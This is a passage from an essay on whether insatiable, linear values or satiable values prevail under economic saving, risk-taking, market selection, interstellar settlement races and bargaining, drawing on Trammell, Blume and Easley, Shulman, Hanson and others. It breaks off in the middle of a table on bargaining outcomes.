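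Higher returns strengthen the case for low curvature much more than the case for patience. At a return of 30%, people with time preferences of 1% and 3% and a curvature of 1 would grow their wealth at 29% and 27%, so the gap between them is the same two points as before. But with a time preference of 1%, people with curvatures of 1 and 2 would grow theirs at 29% and 14.5%. If they started with equal wealth, the first group would have 22,000 times as much as the second after about 70 years. So selection for insatiable values could happen within a lifetime, which partly answers the objection that there won't be time for it. It still wouldn't be fast enough for a tiny minority. A group that started with a millionth of the world's wealth would hold about 18 millionths after twenty years at these rates.

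Small savers also tend to earn lower returns. Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns, and Trammell and Patel report that private firms, which most people can't invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. In the growth formula, a return one percentage point lower slows growth as much as a time preference one point higher. A patient altruist with a modest fortune may therefore fall behind a less patient billionaire.

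Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances. They also suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. A flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally wouldn't discourage saving, but they note that it would still allow capital to become completely concentrated eventually. All these measures require countries to cooperate, because capital can move between them. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country in a little under a decade. At a 100% return, it would take less than a year. If governments did manage to cap inequality, saving more would no longer be an advantage, and Trammell and Patel think control of the future could then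 go to the people with the most children.

These conclusions follow from an assumption about how automated economies work, and the economists aren't certain of it. In a footnote added in January 2026, Trammell says he suspects that the invention of new kinds of goods might slow or even block the acceleration of growth, although he doubts it would do so permanently. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, he also discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself.

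Critics who replied to the essay accepted much of the economics but doubted that it predicts who will own wealth in the future. One argued that AIs would probably end up owning the capital. Rapid change creates new forms of wealth, and AIs would know more about these than human investors, who couldn't just buy some of everything. The human share would then shrink towards zero, however much people saved. Trammell and Patel argue that people might keep political power even when their labour is worthless, because many of them could still threaten serious destruction. The same critic replied that such threats mostly endanger other people, and would endanger states less as machines took over running them.

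The critic also objected that economists treat preferences as fixed, when culture continually reshapes them. I think this is the more general problem, since it applies with or without AI.

Savers can pass on their money, but whether it keeps serving their aims depends on what later generations want. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a reply to Christiano, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that even if people who share his values gained outsized influence, it is unclear that they would make the future go well.

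## Does indifference to risk ruin agents with linear values?

People with low curvature save more because they don't mind bunching their spending in the distant future. For the same reason, they don't mind gambling. Someone with a linear value prefers whichever option offers the largest expected amount of resources, however likely it is to leave her with nothing.

Suppose she can bet at even money, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes a share f of her wealth on a toss, the bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which is largest when f is 1. So she stakes everything every time. After ten tosses her expected wealth is about 6.2 times what she started with, but she has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times as much.

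Over many tosses, wealth grows at an average rate of 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f) per toss, where f is the share of wealth staked. The rate peaks at about 2% when f is 0.2. Gamblers call staking this share the *Kelly rule*. Blume and Easley define it in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) as the betting rule that maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. Someone who values wealth logarithmically follows it automatically, because the growth rate is the change in the logarithm of wealth.

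Here is how bettors with different curvatures would fare if each started with 1 unit of wealth. The typical result is the median, which corresponds to 60 heads in 100 tosses.

| Curvature | Share staked on each toss | Typical wealth after 100 tosses | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
| 0.25 | 67% | about a millionth | 290,000 |
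| 0 | 100% | 0 | 83 million |

A bettor can lose nearly everything by being too bold, whereas excess caution only slows her growth. The linear bettor isn't making a mistake by her own standards, because her plan has by far the highest expected wealth. But if many people like her make such bets, someone else will almost certainly own the future.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and called himself a utilitarian, publicly defended bets of this kind. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats but accepted the pure hypothetical. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, but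 after 100 rounds the chance that anything is left is about 6 in 10^30. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Bankman-Fried whether utilitarian philanthropists would eventually be the richest people in the world because they are indifferent to risk. Bankman-Fried partly agreed, but expected people trying to help the world to be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful". That is plausible for a single large bet, but if these philanthropists keep staking everything, the successful group shrinks with every round.

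Bankman-Fried's downfall, which came with FTX's bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022, is a poor test of the theory. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relays a court report in which Judge Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth. But the judge also said he knew that his trading firm was spending customers' money, and someone who can leave his losses to others has a reason to gamble whatever his values are. Nate Silver told Fortune (2024) that Bankman-Fried was also "not a very good calculator of odds", and misjudging the odds can ruin even a cautious bettor. If the coin really landed heads 45% of the time, someone who staked 20% of her wealth on each toss because she believed the chance was 60% would lose about 4% of her wealth per toss over many tosses.

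### Which investors survive

In a market, the odds depend on what other investors do. In a model Blume and Easley published in 1992, traders follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to invest it. Those who save at the highest rate in the market and divide their savings among possible outcomes in proportion to the true probabilities eventually hold all the wealth. A sufficiently patient trader with logarithmic values and accurate beliefs would choose this rule. Rational traders with other attitudes to risk can lose everything to traders who aren't rational.

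The result changes when traders choose how much to save. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately then prosper most. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended this to every efficient allocation of resources, and found that survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

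The argument in *The Market Organism* (2006) starts from the value of an extra unit of consumption to each of two traders. In an efficient allocation, the ratio of these two values changes only because one trader is more patient or assigned a higher probability to the events that happened. If the ratio grows without limit while total output stays bounded, one trader's consumption must shrink towards zero. The curvature of the traders' utility functions affects how quickly this happens but not whether it does.

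Like Yan, they give each trader a survival index, but theirs combines only patience and accuracy. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. If the economy depends on one toss of the 60% coin each year, believing that the coin is fair lowers a trader's index by 0.02, as much as raising their rate of pure time preference by two percentage points would.

The proof assumes that every trader's curvature is above zero and that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as a trader's consumption approaches zero. A linear value meets neither condition, but a small example suggests that its holder can survive too. Suppose output is 60 in bad years and 100 in good ones, and that a linear trader and a cautious one are equally patient and have accurate beliefs. The linear trader can insure the cautious one, so that the cautious trader receives 50 every year and the linear trader receives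 10 in bad years and 50 in good ones. This arrangement can last for ever. The resulting prices are fair, so the linear trader gains nothing by gambling further. Repeated coin bets would ruin her only if someone kept offering favourable odds on stakes of any size.

Real economies don't meet the model's conditions very well. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total output grows too fast, and when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't insure against everything, the shape of their values can matter for survival. They give an example where irrationally optimistic traders push up asset prices, and traders with accurate beliefs respond by saving less until they vanish. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets reliably eliminate inaccurate traders if output or curvature is bounded, but that this result can't be extended much further. *Market selection in large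 economies* (Massari, 2019) replaces the few traders of earlier models with a continuum of very small ones, and finds that attitudes to risk do affect survival and that lucky traders can beat skilled ones. Settlers spreading through space would have a growing economy and no insurance against many of the dangers they face, so their attitudes to risk would probably matter.

Firms are a closer analogue of a linear agent. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following other rules have a chance of surviving forever. The owners never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses eventually uses it up. Suppose a firm has 20 units of capital and each year has a 60% chance of gaining one unit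 and a 40% chance of losing one. If it keeps all its profits, it has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of ever going bankrupt. If it pays out everything above 20 units, bankruptcy is certain. The owners value dividends linearly, but their firms fail because the owners are too impatient to build up reserves.

### Separate risks and common risks

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave people $25 and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Many bet much more than the Kelly rule recommends, and some bet everything. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, showed that this can be rational for people with logarithmic values, because they have wealth outside the game. On a single toss, the Kelly rule would have someone with $10,000 elsewhere bet about $2,000, so betting all $25 is very cautious.

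The same applies to someone whose cause has many other supporters. Suppose that in each round, a thousand total utilitarians each stake everything on a separate coin and then share the proceeds equally. About 600 of them win each time, so the group's wealth rises by about 20% per round, ten times the growth rate under the Kelly rule. After 20 rounds they have about 38 times what they started with, give or take 10%. If they don't share, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them has anything left by then. If they all bet on the same toss each round, that chance is about 1 in 27,000, whether they share or not.

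Sharing winnings should be easy for total utilitarians, who don't care which of them holds the money. It is harder for people who each want galaxies for themselves, since a winner gains nothing by reimbursing a loser. Each of them could still divide her own stake among many separate bets.

Evolution favours a similar distinction between risks that strike individuals separately and risks that everyone shares. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that in a constant environment, natural selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring. When the environment varies at random, it favours types that are less averse to separate risks than to shared ones. Heller and Nehama describe one version of this result, in which a population grows fastest if its members have linear attitudes to separate risks and logarithmic attitudes to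 shared ones.

Animals don't need to share their winnings, because their offspring spread the risk. If an animal has a 60% chance of leaving two offspring and a 40% chance of leaving none, and each offspring independently faces the same gamble, the animal has a one-in-three chance of founding a line that never dies out. A thousand such animals are almost certain to found at least one. People with linear values could do much the same by settling many star systems whose settlers make their own decisions. A disaster in one system would then usually leave the others unharmed.

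Some risks would still be shared. People with the same values often have the same beliefs, so a single mistake could affect all of them at once. If the thousand utilitarians were wrong about the coins and each landed heads only 40% of the time, they would steadily lose 20% of their pooled wealth per round and have 11% left after ten rounds. Separate settlements that all rely on the same flawed technology have the same problem.

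### When there is a whole to own

A share of a finite universe can't exceed 100%, so even an agent with linear values has reason to be cautious once her share is large, because extra resources become worth less to her. Suppose she has one toss of the 60% coin left. If she owns less than half of everything, she stakes it all, so an extra unit of resources is worth 1.2 units to her. If she owns three quarters, she stakes only the quarter she needs to own everything. An extra unit is then worth only 0.8, because she no longer needs to bet it.

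With many tosses ahead, she does better to bet cautiously long before she owns half. If she started with a trillionth of all resources and staked all she had on each toss, she would need 40 wins in a row to own everything, and the chance of that is about 1 in 750 million. Under the Kelly rule she would typically get there in about 1,400 tosses, and she would almost certainly get there eventually. (This assumes she can bet any amount, which is unrealistic near the end, when nobody else would have enough to bet against her.) So a patient agent with a linear value and plenty of time would avoid ruin, because ruin would stop her from betting on later tosses.

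With only 40 tosses left, the ceiling hardly affects her. Staking everything gives her an expected share about 300 times as large as following the Kelly rule does. A ceiling also doesn't discourage a single enormous gamble, such as staking the Milky Way on a tiny chance of winning the accessible universe.

Bankman-Fried's main caveat about Cowen's game was a related one. He assumed that the two Earths would be in universes that didn't interact, because if they shared a universe, people from the first Earth might have colonised the second anyway. The second Earth would then be worth less than the first, and a 51% chance of gaining it might not justify the risk.

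### Refusing the longest shots

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that ranking outcomes linearly while refusing reckless bets is harder to defend than it seems, because it means turning down some trades that seem worth taking. In its main example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Next he offers 100 years, with 99.9% of the previous probability. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and barely changes the risk, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

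Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of comparing risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*: for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of winning it is better.
- It is *timid*: in some cases, no increase in the size of a prize, however vast, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
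- It is *non-transitive*: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

If people maximise expected value, they are reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value are therefore reckless about creating good lives. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on has infinite expected value, so reckless people would swap whatever they won for another go. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain.

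Timidity has an equally awkward implication. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a winning ticket saves 1,000 lives. Now suppose the prize changes so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by a single life. After 1,000 changes in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, but a timid person can deny this.

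A person can refuse ruinous gambles by passing value through a curve that levels off, so that each extra unit of good counts for less. This makes her timid. But if we measure value by the gambles a person would accept, her values are no longer linear. Whether she still competes for galaxies depends on where the curve levels off.

Another approach gives unlikely good outcomes less weight than their probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind. Suppose a person weights a win by the square of its probability. A 60% chance gets a weight of 0.36, so a chance to double her wealth on the coin is worth only 0.72 of what she already has, and she doesn't bet. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the weight would be 0.64 and she would stake everything. She never chooses a moderate stake, because each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Beckstead and Thomas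 point out that such people are still reckless. She would give up everything she has for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize more than a trillion times as good, because that chance has a weight of one in a trillion.

She could also ignore the most extreme outcomes when their probability falls below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas object that a chance just above the threshold would still justify giving up any certain benefit, and that there is no sensible place to set the threshold. The result also depends on how she groups her decisions. If she judges a whole series of double-or-nothing tosses at once, she will accept a series of 22 but not 23, because the chance of winning 23 in a row is below the threshold. If she judges each toss separately, her chance of winning is always 60%, so she keeps betting until she is ruined.

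In competition over a finite universe, the devil's largest prizes don't matter because nobody could collect them. A total utilitarian could cap value at a thousand times what the accessible universe could provide, which would stop her from being reckless about 10^50,000 years of life. Her value would still be almost exactly linear within the accessible universe, so with a few tosses left and a small share of resources, she would stake everything on the 60% coin. A cap low enough to make her stake only 20% would also make her care much less about the last billion galaxies.

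## Can a value that wants welfare expand as fast as one that wants only expansion?

Savers and gamblers compete in an economy where others mostly respect their property. Nobody owns the distant stars, so each will probably go to whoever reaches it first. Total utilitarians seem badly placed for that race because they want to turn stars into happy lives, and a star used that way can't also be used to build the next wave of ships.

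Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that wanting welfare hardly slows a civilisation's expansion, and Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits him with the first argument of its kind. Shulman imagines two advanced civilisations that start from nearby stars at about the same time and settle an otherwise empty accessible universe. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want star systems full of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, little could be done about the waste. But an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

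### The weight of an instruction

The Eudaimonians plan to behave almost exactly like Locusts until their probes reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then to start creating happiness. Until then, the only extra resources their values require are those needed to remember the plan.

An instruction to turn to welfare later would add very little to a probe. Each probe lands at a star, builds an industry from whatever it finds there, and launches more probes. To do this it has to carry an artificial intelligence, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guesses that the instruction would add about a billionth to that data. It could be as short as "obey the orders that follow", with the details travelling behind the frontier. Data is also only a small part of a probe's mass. If the engines, fuel, shielding and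 factory equipment outweigh it a thousandfold, the instruction adds about a trillionth to the mass of the probe.

If a trillionth more mass reduces speed by a trillionth, the Eudaimonians will be 0.01 light-years, or under four light-days, behind when the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light-years. Shulman considers this lag negligible compared with the effects of chance factors such as meteorite strikes, supernovae and uneven gaps between stars.

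Hanson, an economist whose own models of space settlement are much bleaker, accepted the point in a reply to Shulman, but said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

### What a small lag costs

Even a lag of 0.01 light-years matters because the two civilisations start so close together, 10 light-years apart in one of Shulman's examples. Most galaxies are billions of light-years away and almost equally far from both, so a small difference in speed can decide which civilisation reaches them first.

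In a simple model, both sides fly in straight lines at constant speeds, can fly past each other's settlements, and keep every place they reach first. The model ignores the expansion of space, except that no one can travel more than 10 billion light-years. The slower side's territory is a ball with a radius of about a/(2e), where a is the distance between the starting points and e is the fraction by which that side is slower. If e is a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light-years, far beyond the limit, so the border is almost flat and the split almost even. The table uses a = 10 light-years and, as before, a satiable value that is half satisfied by one star system.

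| Speed lost | What the slower side keeps | Satiable value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 49.96% of everything | just under 1 | 0.4996 |
| One billionth | 12.5% of everything | just under 1 | 0.125 |
| One millionth | two or three galaxies | just under 1 | about 1 in 8 billion |
| One hundredth | perhaps two million stars | 0.9999995 | about 1 in 10^15 |

Shulman's conclusion holds at his estimate of the description's length, but one critic pointed out that rich, interesting lives are probably more complex to specify than simple bliss. If the description were a thousand times longer than Shulman guessed, it would add a billionth to the probe's mass, and his conclusion would fail because Eudaimonians who carried it could lose three quarters of their territory. The Eudaimonians can avoid this by carrying the short instruction and sending the long one later. Extra mass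 also slows a probe less when it already travels close to the speed of light. Another commenter asked who would win if the Eudaimonians raced classical utilitarians who wanted to fill space with matter optimised for bliss. By the same reasoning, neither side would have much of an edge, since both could postpone the part they disagree about.

Departure date matters much more than the weight of the instruction. If two civilisations start ten light-years apart and both travel at nearly the speed of light, the one that leaves a year earlier gets about 55% of the galaxies. A five-year lead gives it 75%. With a ten-year lead, its probes reach the other's home just as the other is ready to leave, and it gets almost all the galaxies. If the two started a million light-years apart, a ten-year lead would make almost no difference.

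A small speed disadvantage stays minor only if the race also ends. If settlers could keep expanding forever, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be too much. In Shulman's example, after a journey of a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind. The faster probes would surround them and take virtually everything, although the Eudaimonians might keep a territory billions of light-years across. In our universe, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race stops while the lag is still small.

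### Copying the plan a billion times

The instruction to turn to welfare must also be copied intact throughout the expansion. If probes hop 10 light-years at a time, it takes a billion generations to travel 10 billion light-years. If the instruction has a one-in-a-billion chance of being lost each time a probe copies itself, only about 37% of the lineages will still have it at the end. A lineage that loses it becomes a Locust, since it keeps expanding and never turns to welfare.

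This may be the most likely way for Locusts to appear. Shulman doubts that many people would build them on purpose, because launching the first probes takes enormous resources and probes that only copy themselves are hard to get excited about.

Living things mutate far too often to keep an instruction intact for a billion generations, but computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given place each generation, and errors strike copies independently. If a probe keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance that the majority is wrong drops to about three in a trillion. After a billion generations, about 99.7% of lineages would still have the instruction intact.

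Error correction protects the text of the instruction, but the minds that carry it out could still change. Assadi describes a future in which digital minds copy and modify themselves to become better at their jobs. They might gradually lose goals that don't help them compete, just as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they even stop being conscious, because consciousness doesn't help them compete economically. If competition stopped at that point, the survivors would be free to choose the future, but they might no longer want what their founders wanted.

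Assadi also gives reasons to think that advanced AI could keep its values for a very long time. It needn't age or die, and its operators might be able to reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. The Eudaimonians need probes that can learn how to build an industry at an unfamiliar star without rethinking what the industry is for. Nobody knows how hard that is, and Locusts can put any effort it takes into speed instead.

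The answer also depends on how many generations settlement takes. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on. It contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement that uses limited resources and takes few generations. At the extreme, one solar system could launch a probe directly at every reachable galaxy. There would then be only one generation of journeys between galaxies, so selection would have little time to change values except within galaxies.

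### Burning the commons

The Locusts' more serious advantage is that they are willing to waste resources. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who send "seeds" from one oasis, such as a star, to the next. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to the first arrival. Settlers differ in their values, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

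In his model, a colony grows for a while and then launches N seeds, of which one in A survives the flight. Each generation covers distance x in time T. The fastest settlers choose how long to wait, how far to send their seeds and how sturdy to make them to maximise x/T while keeping N/A at 1 or more. At the maximum, N/A is exactly 1, so one seed per colony survives on average. If two survived, a lineage could launch sooner with half as many seeds, still replace itself, and pull ahead.

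Nothing is left over for anyone's welfare at the frontier. Like total utilitarians, these settlers are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. But they discount any return that falls behind it, including welfare on a settled planet.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His settlers abandon resources that grow too slowly, possibly including most starlight and most of the mass of stars. A slower wave with different values could live on what they leave. If it started from the same place and moved at 79% of the speed, it would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49.

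Shulman's Locusts leave less behind. He expects those who fall behind the frontier to keep helping the leaders, for example by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that makes the leaders a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would also do some of this, whenever they gained more than they gave up. But such sacrifices are worth most early on, when a small gain in speed can decide what happens to billions of galaxies. They are worth less as the universe fills up, and the Eudaimonians have no reason to burn the last stars they settle.

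Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) gives an example in which the Eudaimonians could fall behind. Locusts arrive in a galaxy and burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. By the Eudaimonians' standards, burning a galaxy is worthwhile only if it wins more than one other galaxy on average. Near the start of the race it might win many, but later it might win only half a galaxy, and then only the Locusts would burn it. So the Eudaimonians lose some ground even when they plan perfectly.

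How much those who value welfare lose depends on how long they must keep burning galaxies to keep up. In the worst case, keeping up would require burning every galaxy except those settled in the final step. About 0.03% of galaxies, or 6 million out of 20 billion, would then survive if each step were a million light-years, and 27% would survive if each step were a billion. Keeping only 6 million galaxies would be a disaster for a total utilitarian, although that many would satisfy any number of people with modest wants.

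The speed of light limits how much a civilisation can gain by burning more fuel. Probes that already average 99.9% of light speed can gain at most another 0.1%, however much fuel they use. That gain still matters between civilisations that start 10 light-years apart, but if both can get that close to light speed using little fuel, neither has much reason to burn galaxies to go faster.

### Holding what one has settled

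Most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so its value depends mainly on who holds the interior. Hanson is more hopeful about this in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) than in his earlier paper. He describes life near the edge of the wave of settlement about a million years from now, and gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Frontier life in his scenario is hard, with almost no luxuries. But he points out that settlers can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to people who stay put at oases far behind the frontier.

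Those who stay have an advantage in defence. Travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use far more than it gained, so the interior belongs to whoever left settlers there. According to Hanson, each group's share of a region is proportional to its share of the frontier when the wave passed, multiplied by the fraction of oases where it left settlers. Suppose Eudaimonians and Locusts each make up half of the frontier, and the Eudaimonians leave settlers at every oasis but the Locusts at only one in ten. The Eudaimonians would then hold about 91% of the settled oases. People who want to do something with a star have more reason to stay there than Locusts, who want to move on.

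In 1998, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that competing regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

Assadi lists three things that could prevent an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. The standard example of competition leading to such an outcome is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the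 Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Distance could protect a civilisation in space in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of space will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, making invasion between them impossible.

Carlsmith is much less sure about the period before then. People often tell him confidently that war in space favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. If attackers had the advantage, Eudaimonians would have to match the Locusts' weapons instead of protecting themselves with a small part of their resources, and Locusts who enjoy building weapons would never agree to stop.

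One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and inferred that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the value of the future. That seems too optimistic. Even if every settled star were impossible to conquer, Locusts with a speed advantage of one in a million would reach nearly all of the galaxies first, and the Eudaimonians couldn't take those galaxies from them.

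A critic of Shulman worried that settlers might have to spend all their resources defending themselves against their neighbours. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are large. He conceded that the need for defence could spoil very long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and the same energy allows more computation. But settlers could use up their resources quickly instead.

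That option is much more useful to some people than to others. A total utilitarian who expects an invasion in a million years can turn a star system into happy lives before then and leave the invaders very little. She loses only what she would have gained by waiting for a colder universe. Someone who wants one village to last as long as possible can't get what he wants any sooner, so he has to keep the village safe the whole time.

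### Values that can't wait

Shulman's argument works best for a total utilitarian with no pure time preference. Such a person doesn't care when happy lives happen, so she loses nothing by racing for billions of years except the resources that the race consumes. Even a slight time preference changes this. At a discount rate of one billionth a year, far too low to notice in daily life, a happy galaxy 10 billion years from now is worth only about one 22,000th as much as a happy galaxy today. The Eudaimonians' engineers could program the probes with a lower discount rate, but the Eudaimonians would still have to care enough about that distant galaxy to launch them.

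Other values constrain what people do during the race. Carlsmith uses Paul Christiano's term *strategy-stealing assumption* for the idea that people with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so have no inherent disadvantage. The assumption would fail if only the rivals were willing to lie, cheat and steal, or if the most competitive strategy caused suffering. It could also fail if people with good values had frail biological humans to protect or wanted to think carefully before acting. The example of the ten-year lead shows how much they could lose by taking time to think if the Locusts were close by and ready to leave.

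A critic suggested that every probe that ran out of energy might feel something like starvation, in which case the harm from the race could outweigh all the happiness that followed. Hanson's result makes this more worrying, because if only one seed in a trillion survives, there are nearly a trillion failures for each new settlement. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, and that they run at higher temperatures, which makes computation less efficient. He therefore thought their total computation would be small compared with what settlers could later do with whole star systems. The critic came to think he had been at least somewhat too pessimistic. Negative utilitarians wouldn't accept Shulman's reply, since in their view later happiness can't make up for any suffering along the way.

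People who want a good life for themselves and their families can't postpone it either, but they don't need to, because they need so few resources that they could live comfortably at home while their probes raced. Early on, though, a civilisation has only its home's resources. If its people's comfort delayed the first launch by a year, the civilisation would lose 5% of the accessible universe, or a billion galaxies, in the example above.

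People with no interest in distant galaxies can skip the race for them. Someone whose wants are 99% met by 99 star systems loses almost nothing when Locusts take the rest, provided the Locusts can't take those 99 as well. If Hanson is right about the resources conquest requires, such people don't have to match the Locusts' total strength, only ensure that capturing each system takes more resources than it is worth. This argument doesn't cover weapons that use few resources to destroy a system without capturing it. Hanson thinks such weapons might exist, though a Locust who wants only territory would gain little by using one.

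People with very modest wants can also insure against loss by holding several distant territories. If a territory of 99 star systems has an even chance of surviving, 20 such territories far enough apart to face separate risks have only about a one-in-a-million chance of all being lost. Together they take up fewer than 2,000 stars. But the risk has to stay low for a very long time. A single territory with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling each year has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10 billion years, and it may have to last several times longer than that before the expansion of space puts it beyond the reach of other galaxies. Survivors would have to keep resettling whatever their neighbours lost, so even people with very modest wants would need to remain able to expand.

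## What do linear and satiable values get when they bargain?

People with satiable values need so little that both they and people with linear values would usually do better by agreeing to divide the galaxies than by racing or fighting for them. How much each side gains depends on what it would have without an agreement and on whether the two sides can trust each other to keep one.

### Moral trade

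Ordinary trade works because people have different tastes, needs or resources. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trade that becomes possible because people have different moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. In return for a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he cares about. Victoria spends a modest sum and roughly doubles the suffering she prevents.

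People who completely disagree on one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both prefer that all the money go to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity.

Ord compares every possible deal with the default, which is what would happen without a deal. People who are free to refuse will accept a deal only if they think it beats the default. When no fixed option beats the default for everyone, a lottery or a side payment might. For example, if two people each slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project, they could flip a coin to decide which project to work on together. The default also matters a lot in bargains over galaxies.

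### Dividing the accessible universe

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people have common-sense moral views and a small group are total utilitarians. Under a deal between them, the majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the total utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy. The total utilitarians lose one galaxy in 20 billion, and the galaxies the majority gives up would have added almost nothing to what it cares about. A similar deal could work with environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, another of Forethought's examples, as long as they don't want every reachable planet left untouched.

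We can estimate what each side would get using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, who suggested that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the default. The rule needs no common unit of value, because doubling the scale on which we measure one side's gains doubles the product for every division, so the best division stays the same.

Suppose two parties would otherwise fight, with an even chance that either wins everything. One has a linear value. The other has the satiable value x/(x + 0.001), where x is its share of all resources, scaled up slightly so that owning everything is worth exactly 1. Each can expect 0.5 from the fight. The Nash rule picks the x that maximises

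(0.5 − x) × (1.001x/(x + 0.001) − 0.5).

The answer is about 0.031. The satiable party gets 3.1% of the resources, and each party achieves about 97% of its best outcome.

The linear party gives up a fraction x of its best outcome, and the satiable party falls short of its own by about 0.001/x. With even odds, the Nash rule roughly equalises these losses, so x is about the square root of 0.001. If the satiable value is half met by a single star system out of 2 × 10^21, the same reasoning gives its holders about 45 billion star systems, a little under half of the Milky Way. Each side then loses about two parts in 100 billion of its best outcome, so Forethought's division is close to the division under the Nash rule.

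Uneven odds change the result less than one might expect. Here is the first example again with different chances of winning the fight:

| Satiable party's chance of winning | Its share of resources in the deal | Its value without and with a deal | Linear party's value without and with a deal |
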